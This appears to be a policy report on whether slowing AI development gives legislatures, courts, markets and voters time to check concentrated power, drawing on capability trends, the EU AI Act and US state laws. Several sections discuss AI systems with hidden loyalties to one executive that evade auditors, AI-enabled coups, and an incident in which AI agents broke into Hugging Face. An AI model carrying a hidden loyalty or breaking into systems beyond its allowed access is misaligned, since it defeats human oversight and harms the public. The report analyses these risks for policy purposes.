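# Slowing AI development so that legislatures, courts, markets and publics can still check power

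## What does it mean to slow AI so that checks on power keep up?

Some people who fear that artificial intelligence will give a few companies, officials or states lasting control over everyone else want to slow its development so that the institutions that check power can keep up. Those institutions normally take months or years to act, and AI can change a good deal in that time. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, in a draft with no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind that can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators then added such rules. The Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the proposal, which is ordinary for a large law. By contrast, the share of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work that OpenAI's agents (AI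 programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own) completed rose from an estimated 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

Concentration of power means that one person or a small group gains control over a state, an economy or armed force, and others can no longer contest or reverse that control. A company with a huge market share has a lot of power but can still lose it to a better product, and a president with a large majority can lose the next election. The fear is that someone will gain power that nobody can take away, either by outgrowing every rival or through the kind of takeover that Tom Davidson and colleagues describe in their report on AI-enabled coups.

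Legislatures, courts, regulators, competitors, the press and voters are the usual checks on power, but they need months or years to limit it or take it away. Elections happen every few years, and a rival company has to raise money and hire people before it can undercut anyone. Some of this slowness is useful, because a court has to hear both sides to be a good check on power. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, observes that regulators used to slower technological change struggle to keep up with the current pace, and that uncertainty about where AI is heading tempts them to put off acting.

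### How fast AI is moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a person would need. Its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that this length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months and has reached about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a METR estimate from earlier in November that the benchmark scores of models from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If task lengths kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about eleven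 times in the time the AI Act took to go from first draft to entry into force.

The exact numbers are too uncertain to rely on. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The Anthropic estimate is less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

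There is also a dispute about whether such tests measure anything that matters outside them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at real work inside two AI companies and finds 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark scores would imply the same success rate at OpenAI on tasks 33 times as long. METR's own update also suggests that models lack judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Running a ministry or a police force takes judgment and reliability, so anyone hoping to do it with machines may have to wait longer than METR's chart suggests. Still, in the OpenAI research that Naam draws on, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March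 and October, so even a sceptic's data show AI changing faster than legislation does.

### Later, or more slowly

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, which could take months (a fast takeoff) or many years (a slow one). Those who expect a fast takeoff usually point to automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and each improvement speeds up the next. METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, though human researchers still direct the work.

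A slowdown is any deliberate measure that makes the most advanced AI improve later or more slowly than it otherwise would, or reach users later. A delay and a slower pace can affect a legislature very differently. Suppose lawmakers start work only when AI can clearly do an official's job, they need three years to pass a law, and the dangerous capability arrives one year after that warning. A two-year halt before the warning would push every date back two years, so the law would still be two years late. If the gap between warning and danger were four years instead of one, the law would arrive in time. A delay does help if lawmakers are already at work when it begins, but that is far from certain.

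The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) lists concentrated power among its reasons for slowing down, wants to spread AI development over a longer period. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, speaks in Axios' *First look* of "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. A longer takeoff does not by itself guarantee that checks on power will keep up. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes researchers who argue that people could lose influence through step-by-step progress alone, without anyone plotting it, as machines become the more competitive choice for labour, decisions and even companionship.

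Proposals for slowing AI come in three main kinds.

A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the compute that a training run, a company or a country may use. Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI, and regulators measure it in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Compute caps are attractive because inspectors can find and count physical chips and data centres.

A pause halts some kind of AI training or research for a set time or until a condition is met. One company can pause by itself, but it will fall behind any that continue. A pause across companies or countries requires a law or an agreement.

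Under staged deployment, a developer releases a model to successively larger groups of users instead of to everyone at once. This gives outsiders longer to adjust, but internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model, can continue throughout. The speed-up that METR measured came from unreleased Anthropic models.

### An indirect measure

None of these forbids any particular abuse of power. A compute cap applies equally to a company that wants to sell tax software and one that wants to help a president govern without a parliament. Both can do whatever the cap allows, and the rest once it lifts. The cap gives everyone else more time to respond, so its effect on power depends entirely on how they use that time: whether a legislature passes a law, a rival catches up, or a newspaper finds the story. If they do nothing, the slowdown mostly just delays the outcome.

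A direct measure targets the abuse of power itself. Examples include an audit of what a developer does with its strongest model, a rule on who may use that model and for what, and a ban on replacing the officials whose refusal could stop an illegal order. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, count power-concentrating mechanisms among the "grand challenges" of a fast takeoff. The summary by Forethought, the research group that published the work, recommends setting up institutions and policies now to guard against hard-to-reverse concentration of power. *Liberty by Design* recommends that the United States modernise its government and military with AI and strengthen oversight at the same time. It argues that automating the executive branch without new checks would give leaders more power than citizens could ever take back.

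Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) favours restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, and warns that broad ones could reduce competition or keep advanced AI for "the blessed few". That is a reasonable default, but somebody has to foresee the abuse and write the rule before it happens. A slowdown is a blunter tool that can help against abuses nobody has yet thought of, but it also gives extra time to everybody, including the people planning the abuse.

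Direct measures also take time. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, going through internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic finished training two further models. Then, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as protecting commercial secrets and keeping a roadmap for going faster out of other developers' hands, and he may be right. But Anthropic had invited this review, which examined how fast its models were improving. An inspector looking for misuse of power in an unwilling company would probably need longer and see less. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development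 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), AI companies have supplied most of what outsiders know about the technology and its risks, while the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

Slowdowns complement direct measures, because the extra time is mainly for putting audits, access rules and stronger courts in place. Forethought adds that some remedies, such as agreements to share power or reforms that make institutions faster, are feasible only if people work on them before the fastest period of change begins.

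### Two reasons for slowing AI

Most calls to slow AI aim to gain time for safety research rather than for checks on power. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the case at length in a 2026 essay, the tenth in his series on how to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act as people intend). If developers build each generation of AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, people may lose control of it. Slowing down gives researchers more time at each step.

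Asia Times mentions the two purposes together, as time for "society and safety research" to catch up, and calls the concentration of AI power arguably the greater threat. A slowdown can serve both purposes, but may not serve them equally well, because each requires different things to happen during it. For safety, researchers have to learn something. Technical knowledge is seldom lost, so even a badly run pause will probably leave them knowing more than when it began. Checks on power, however, could end up weaker. Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that the concentration of power can get worse during a pause, and that it is harder to say when one is ready if the goal is general "preparation".

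The safety case for slowing AI also comes with a rough rule for when to stop waiting. Carlsmith assumes that an average person has a 0.75% risk of dying in any year, and that humanity has a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would remove both risks, each year of delay leaves people exposed to them for another year. Waiting is still worthwhile if the year lowers the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. All of these assumptions can be disputed, but they make a rough comparison possible. It is much harder to estimate how a year's delay changes the chance of a government that nobody can remove, and delay might even raise it.

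The sharpest difference is over who runs the slowdown. Someone who cares only about keeping AI under control could accept a single project, under a single authority, that develops the technology carefully while everyone else stops. Someone who cares about the distribution of power may want to avoid exactly that arrangement. Carlsmith grants that slowing AI could leave more time to integrate it into society in a way that preserves checks and balances, and that it might prevent one nation from seeking military supremacy. But concentration of power is also one of his central worries about slowing AI, especially if one country or coalition, even a democratic one, would enforce the restraint through AI-powered military dominance. He calls it "quite unobvious" whether some kinds of restraint would help or harm the distribution of power, and he leaves the full analysis undone because his subject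 is safety.

This report examines whether slowing AI leaves power more widely held than it would otherwise be, and which ways of slowing it do so. There are two objections. The first is that a slowdown that binds everyone needs an enforcer that can check whether companies and states obey and compel them to, and a body that strong may itself become a power that nobody can contest. The second is that if only the more accountable developers and countries slow down, the lead (the front-runner's advantage, measured in months of progress) may pass to those who answer to nobody.

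## Why might slower AI progress leave power more widely held?

Even a dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and judges to run a country, and any of them can refuse an order. In 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Economic power is also fairly spread out among countries and companies. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company earns even 1%.

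AI could let leaders do without other people's cooperation. Supporters of a slowdown hope it would give societies time to find new checks on power before they lose the old ones.

### How AI could help a few people take over

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and other skills useful for seizing a country. AI was far short of that at the time. In their view, the danger comes from AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. AI progress affects each of these differently.

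A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey that leader alone. Forethought does not expect this by default, because many people will press for AI that follows the law, especially in the armed forces. But a head of state might insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and in a standoff with a rival power the army might deploy it before anyone has settled what it should do with an illegal order. The link to speed is indirect, since competition, a crisis or a determined president can lead to the deployment of military AI loyal to one person even if AI is improving slowly. Fast progress adds to the pressure, though, because generals who expect a rival's weapons to improve every few months will be less willing to wait for testing.

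An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the government or company using it while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. It could then help build the next generation of AI and pass the loyalty on, until AI secretly loyal to the same person was running parts of the army. Forethought judged in 2025 that this would be very hard to do undetected. Avoiding detection becomes easier if outside auditors have much weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and easier still if AI has replaced the human researchers who might have noticed something odd. Rapid automated AI research could cause both.

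Speed matters most because it increases the advantage of having exclusive access to the best AI. If everyone had AI that was good at strategy and hacking, different groups could still keep each other in check. But developers use their models internally for months before releasing them, and faster progress widens the gap between internal and public models during that time. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A company with a four-month lead could then have an advantage about as large as the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which came out about three years apart. Executives might also keep the best models to themselves, since they would no longer need to give human researchers access.

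The evidence for this argument is thin because the technology does not yet exist. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". He also acknowledges that the historical parallels are weaker for companies than for heads of state.

Forethought mainly recommends audits, rules on the use of AI, more government oversight and wider access to powerful models. These have to be in place before AI can help much with a coup. A slowdown is not one of Forethought's main recommendations, but slower progress leaves more time to build these protections.

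### What a four-month lead is worth

A simple illustrative model shows why the pace of AI progress might matter so much. If AI capability doubles every T months and the leading developer is L months ahead of the next, the leader has doubled its capability L/T times since it was where the follower is now. The leader's capability is therefore 2^(L/T) times the follower's.

| Doubling time (T) | Advantage from a 4-month lead | Doublings during a 24-month lawmaking process |
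|---|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 times | 6 |
| 1 month | 16 times | 24 |
| Half a month | 256 times | 48 |

By METR's latest estimate, the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles roughly every four months. Making three years of progress in four months would be a ninefold speed-up, which would shorten that doubling time to about two weeks.

If lawmakers need 24 months to pass a law, the last column shows that AI will be 64 times as capable when they finish as when they started if T is 4, but only four times as capable if T is 12. Many laws take longer than that. A law based on the AI that existed when drafting began is much more likely to still make sense when T is 12.

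The middle column makes a slowdown look better than it is, because it keeps the lead at four months while the pace changes. If every developer slows down threefold, the doubling time rises from 4 months to 12, and a follower that is one doubling behind needs 12 months to make it up. T and L have both tripled, so the leader is still twice as capable as the follower. But everyone else has 12 months to respond to the lead instead of 4, which is time in which a regulator can finish an inspection or a rival can raise money.

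That extra time is also dangerous if the leader already has AI that could help it stage a coup, because it would have that AI to itself for a year instead of four months. Slowing everyone down is therefore much more useful before anyone has such AI than after.

Slower AI progress shrinks the leader's advantage if the time followers need to catch up does not depend on the pace of AI. Hiring people, building data centres and learning to copy a competitor's product all take time. Suppose followers always match the leader's current abilities 12 months later. The leader would be eight times as capable as its followers if capabilities doubled every 4 months, but only twice as capable if they doubled every 12 months. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggests that employees who move between AI companies also help to stop any one of them from getting too far ahead.

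It is unclear how much catching up works like this. Forethought notes that less well-funded developers can often replicate the best models one to two years later, partly because the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. That fall comes from algorithmic progress, so a slowdown that covered algorithmic research would also slow catching up, and the gap might barely change.

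A limit that applied only to the leader would narrow the gap. If the leader's doubling time rose to 12 months while the follower's stayed at 4, the follower would close a one-doubling gap in six months. It would then overtake the leader unless the limit applied to it too. That change of leader would be good for the distribution of power only if the new leader were no more dangerous than the old one.

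Automated research could have the opposite effect. Suppose the leader automates its research first and starts doubling every month, while the follower continues to double every four. After four months, a twofold advantage would become sixteenfold. This situation most worries people who expect a fast takeoff. Slowing the leader here would stop a small lead from becoming a very large one, in addition to stretching everybody's timetable.

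None of these ratios measures power. A model that can finish a two-week task does not give its owner twice the power of one that can finish a one-week task. Some advantages matter only above a threshold. AI that cannot reliably operate a drone is little use for replacing a drone pilot, even if it is 256 times better than its nearest competitor at writing software. But a twofold advantage might be decisive if it let one side break into the other's computers and not the reverse.

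Political power also depends on what people expect each other to do. In the AXRP interview, Davidson discusses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed when soldiers become convinced that the rest of the army has already accepted them. Davidson thinks secret control of 10% of military AI might be enough for a coup if the other 90% was designed to stay out of a constitutional crisis. We can't predict from a doubling time when someone will be able to get that 10%.

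A second developer of roughly equal ability could make a coup much harder. Two companies that train their models separately could check each other's AI for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI control a robot and the other's shut it down. A slowdown that kept two or three developers close in ability would be valuable even if it didn't help the hundreds of companies further behind.

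### Power can also concentrate slowly

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of influence that nobody plans, and it can happen without a coup or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Governments need their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, and companies need workers. If governments and companies replace people with AI, ordinary people will have very little left to bargain with. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes AI as giving power to those who control it by "progressively replacing the need for humans".

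In *New 80k problem profile*, a summary of her own work, Hadshar says that automation could concentrate power by making human labour less valuable, by giving small groups large AI workforces, and by giving one developer a huge advantage. She makes only the third conditional on an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress as AI improves itself, so the first two can happen at any speed.

A company might even outgrow the state legally, a possibility Forethought mentions but leaves out of its main analysis. A company that produces 1% of a country's output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%, would account for half of all output after about 20 years. If slower AI progress cut the company's growth to 10% a year, reaching half would take about 70 years. The country would hold many more elections in that time, but the company would still reach half of all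 output through growth alone.

Extra years are most useful while people still have bargaining power. While employers need them, workers can strike, and they might win a share in the ownership of AI companies or legal protections that survive automation. Once nobody needs their work, a strike achieves nothing, so a slower transition gives them longer to make these demands effectively. This argument seems right, but it depends on people noticing what they are losing. Unlike a coup, which is hard to miss, a long series of reasonable decisions to automate may never produce a moment when the public feels it has to act.

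Slow progress also does not guarantee that many developers share the market. *The future of AI*, a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats speed (fast or gradual progress) and centralisation (one dominant developer or several competing ones) as separate variables in its five main scenarios.

In the "Plateau" scenario, AI runs into technical limits. One ending is close to what supporters of a slowdown would like. Small, cheap models run on phones and laptops, local communities adapt them to their own needs, and most people have time to adjust. In the other ending, the leading company makes one more breakthrough, and four months later a rival matches it with a model that anyone can download. Hackers remove the safeguards and cybercrime surges. In response, governments ban the open publication of the largest models. Small businesses then have to buy protection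 from the few companies that sell closed ones, which gives those companies more power.

"Big AI" starts from AI agents that are very useful but still need human oversight. A few companies gain control anyway, because the United States moves to restrict open models after a series of deepfake crises and investors demand closed systems. In one ending, even governments cannot challenge these companies. Slower research would not by itself change the restrictions or investors' demands.

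These scenarios were invented to help policymakers plan, so they can't be used to estimate how likely each outcome is. AI has also advanced faster than in "Plateau", where models still struggled with basic reasoning tasks in 2026. But the scenarios are plausible enough to show why a slowdown needs policies on competition and access too. Without those policies, a slowdown could give the existing leaders more time to sign up customers and lobby for rules that suit them.

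### Extra time for a would-be autocrat

A slowdown also helps someone planning to take over. Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one by one. Venezuela is his clearest example of the whole process, and he sees Hungary as a recent case of a country moving toward it. The leader puts loyalists in the courts and the legislature and changes the law, mostly in the open. This takes years, so slower AI development gives the leader more time to do it.

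A president who wants loyal military robots could use a pause in AI development to finish capturing the institutions that would have blocked the purchase. New safeguards might not last either. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority may remove protections against concentrated power when they become inconvenient. Extra time to pass laws would help little if a president could quickly get rid of them.

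A would-be autocrat must keep relying on people until the technology arrives. Suppose loyal military AI would have arrived in the third year of an American president's first term, before the next presidential election, but a slowdown delays it by six years. To still be in office when it arrives, the president would have to win re-election and then stay beyond the constitutional limit of two elected terms, all while depending on human soldiers who could refuse to help.

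That reply is much weaker in a country without real elections. Davidson thinks China and Russia face a very large risk of an AI-enabled executive coup because their leaders have already removed many of the usual checks. Such a leader can wait nine years without facing a real election. A slowdown might still give rival officials time to organise, but it might equally give the leader time to find and dismiss them. The case for slowing AI is strongest where voters, courts and soldiers can still resist a leader.

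Slower progress also makes it riskier to rely on an AI model's hidden loyalty. A company that trains a secretly loyal model has to worry that somebody will run a better test on a stored copy five years later. Davidson thinks that, for much of an intelligence explosion, executives who considered this might conclude that they would probably get caught. If progress is slower, they have to keep the secret for longer before they can use the model's loyalty, and auditors have longer to improve their tests. Later tests can only help if someone preserves the models and lets outsiders examine them.

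### Slowing down too late

Many proposals for slowing AI focus on the last stage before superintelligence, which may be too late to keep power widely held. Reistad, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stable totalitarianism needs only mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security, all of which require weaker AI than a machine takeover that kills everyone. Davidson similarly argues that a president with a loyal robot army would not need brilliant strategic advice from an AI to stage a coup, because the strategy would be obvious.

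This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to let AI advance to roughly human level and then stop. By then the army may have bought its robots and the police may have automated surveillance. A pause on new models would leave both in place.

Slowing the last stage would still help, because other routes to power probably need more advanced AI. Davidson expects AI to learn strategic planning later than skills such as coding and mathematics, where training works better because computers can check the answers automatically. A company that wanted to take over through secretly loyal military AI would also have to control hundreds of different systems without military engineers noticing, which he thinks might be too difficult. Slowing the last stage could help prevent a company from gaining the ability to do this, even if it did nothing about a president with loyal robots.

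Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence argue that it would prevent extreme concentration of power, because nobody can monopolise a technology that does not exist. Critics answer that dangerous concentration may not require superintelligence, so the ban would have to cover AI at around human level and might have to begin soon. Supporters reply that this makes little practical difference, because if human-level AI could quickly improve itself into superintelligence, any effective ban would have to stop development before human level anyway.

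That reply works for general-purpose AI but is weaker for narrow systems, because a government could comply with a ban on human-level AI and still build armed drones and face-recognition networks. A ban would remove one way of gaining an overwhelming advantage, but countries would still need rules on what their militaries and police can automate. The ban would also need an enforcer, which could itself become a threat.

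People may not do anything useful with the extra time. Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, argues that AI companies are largely ignoring the dangers that would remain even if AI reliably did what its operators wanted. He favours a pause but concedes that it might not improve the chances of solving these problems, since most people care little about subjects such as the welfare of AI systems. Concentration of power is a more promising case because plenty of people care about whether they can remove their government, though they may disagree about which government is the threat.

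A commenter on *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems* supports preparing for a slowdown and would emphasize avoiding concentration of power during it more than most pause supporters do. The commenter would also wait until AI can greatly speed up work on the remaining problems. Waiting makes some sense for hidden loyalties, because auditors with better AI may find ones that today's auditors would miss. It makes much less sense for military robots, because better advice on preventing a coup will come too late once a president has an army that will obey any order.

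## Would legislatures, courts, markets and publics use the extra time?

Checking a powerful company or official takes four steps. Someone has to notice what is going on, a body with authority has to decide what to do, someone has to act on the decision (by hiring inspectors, say, or building a rival product), and someone has to enforce it against people who would rather ignore it. A slowdown helps most when people are already working on the next step. For example, a standards committee with two more years can finish its standards. A slowdown helps much less when everybody is waiting for some event before they act, because slower AI may just delay that event.

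Much recent AI law began with a shock from the technology itself. European legislators wrote rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a sudden change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited Mythos as her reason for backing a federal AI bill with a Republican colleague. If AI had improved at half the speed, Mythos would have come later, and the bill probably would have too. Congress would have had more time between Mythos and whatever comes after it, but it would not have started any earlier.

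### Where each check gets stuck

Legislatures usually notice a problem long before they can agree on an answer. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to *Radical Optionality*. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and have promised to investigate AI companies. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Two more years would not settle that kind of dispute, but they would help members who have already started drafting bills, and they would bring another election.

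Slower AI development would let courts finish more cases while the rulings still mattered. A judge can rule only after someone has learned of an issue and sued over it, but most of the delay comes later, in hearings and appeals. For example, the first draft of Trahan's bill would have blocked, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" AI development. Bullock points out that no earlier statute of this kind uses the phrase, so there is no firm precedent for how judges would read it, and the litigation could easily outlast the three years.

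Regulators' main delay is in acting. *Radical Optionality* says it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. Extra time helps with this delay more reliably than with any other, as long as somebody pays for the work. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much government money as its American counterpart, and *Radical Optionality* says even the British sum is far too small.

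Competitors notice a good product the day it goes on sale and can decide within a week to copy it, but building their own version takes longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, puts the best downloadable models only months behind the best closed ones. A slowdown therefore mainly helps rivals who are short of money or data centres rather than research. A rival also can't copy a model that the leader keeps for internal use, because it may not know the model exists.

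Voters have the most predictable timetable, since American presidential elections come every four years whatever happens in AI. Slowing AI's doubling time from 4 months to 12 would cut the number of doublings between presidential elections from twelve to four. Voters also seem to have noticed AI. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of respondents said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in the midterms. The poll doesn't show what they want done about it, and many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

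### The EU's AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The European Union has taken a broad AI law through more of these steps than the United States has. Deciding on the AI Act took 39 months, from April 2021 to August 2024, including about a year of negotiation over rules for general-purpose models. Developers of those models had to follow the rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine violators until August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release and more than five years after the original proposal.

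The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include AI in hiring, policing, border control and the courts. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review. Passing the postponement took eight months, compared with 39 for the Act itself. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

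If the most advanced AI had not advanced for two years from August 2024, the models of August 2026 would have arrived in August 2028. Enforcement would have changed most. The Commission would have held its power to fine developers for two years before those models appeared, and could have practised using it on weaker ones. Both sets of high-risk duties would also have begun by then. Without that pause, employers and police forces can use the models of August 2026 for at least 16 months before the main duties start.

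That assumes nobody would have postponed the duties again. The standards were late for old and simple AI as well as for new AI, and a halt would have removed one reason to hurry. A halt might also have removed a major reason for the postponement, the fear that regulation was holding European companies back. A worldwide slowdown would have eased that fear, but one only in Europe would have made it worse.

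Two more years would have done least to help regulators notice incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in that duty. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The paper argues that similar incidents may go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose, and extra time would not help regulators respond to incidents they never hear about. The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so even perfect enforcement would not stop a leader from building a loyal robot army.

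Still, the two years would have been valuable in Europe, because the statute already set dates and officials had a list of things to do. The United States had no such statute in 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, that summer, but the governor vetoed it in September. Congress did not pass such a law, and a two-year slowdown might not have changed that.

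### What American institutions did in 2026

American institutions came under much more pressure in 2026 from Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and an election. Most of what they produced gives outsiders more information about AI companies, but very little of it lets anyone stop a company.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
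| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, and a state agency can write some rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Similar duties, plus outside audits |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill that one sponsor is rewriting | None unless it passes |
| Federal Trade Commission probe | Confirmed on 30 September | Can use the commission's existing powers, but adds none |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September | None, because it is voluntary |
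| Export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 | Issued on 12 June | In practice forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from the public |

The three state laws create duties that a state can enforce to disclose, report and submit to audits, but a developer that meets them can still build whatever it likes. Bullock describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing only a short, general safety document, and he sees no realistic way to use that law to make the document match those of xAI's competitors.

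Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but the developer hires and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and the Illinois law gives no agency explicit authority to write rules against this. More time would not help state officials fix either problem, because they would need new powers from the legislature.

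A federal law could supply some of those powers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released their draft bill in early June. The bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing body, and let it license auditors and set rules for them. Bullock notes that even then, CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings.

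The two sponsors then introduced the FRONTIER Act, but by November they disagreed about it. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Obernolte and other House Republicans hope to pass the summer's bill before the Democratic majority takes its seats on 3 January. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues report that her version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Waiting a month probably helps her, but whether it helps the country depends on whether the new Congress passes anything.

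The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies and sue them for deceptive or anti-competitive conduct. Its industry-wide investigation, which an official confirmed to Reuters, could therefore restrain a developer without any new law. But the commission has also been working against state AI laws. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

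The White House accord signed by President Trump and six technology companies covers internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press and others reported at the time. The accord is not legally binding, but it may still be of some use to a journalist or shareholder who wants to embarrass a company that ignores its promise.

Only the export order took a model away from the public. About two months after the Mythos announcement, the administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Bullock calls the legal basis potentially questionable and notes that Anthropic got no due process. A few officials could use the year's fastest check at their own discretion, which should trouble anyone worried about concentrated power.

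### Time that opponents use

Companies and officials who dislike a check can use the extra time to weaken it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and then postponed its start. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law. In May 2026, two years after passing the law and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder one that relies on notices, so the original never took effect. EPIC, a privacy group, complains that the replacement drops many important safety and testing requirements.

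Utah's experience was more encouraging. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back. The primary may have had little to do with AI, but it gave him a second chance within a year, and slower AI development would leave time for more such chances.

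Fiefia was also among 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter in June against the three-year block on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in Washington on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At one doubling every 4 months, three years is nine doublings. A slowdown would make such a block less harmful, but the block would also keep states from using much of the extra time.

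The industry's case for one national standard has some merit, even if it may also be an excuse for delay. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the same panel that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. If he is right, fifty different AI laws could protect the largest companies from competition. EPIC's Alan Butler answered that Congress could give companies one standard by matching the strongest state protections instead of overriding them. That seems better, if Congress can pass it.

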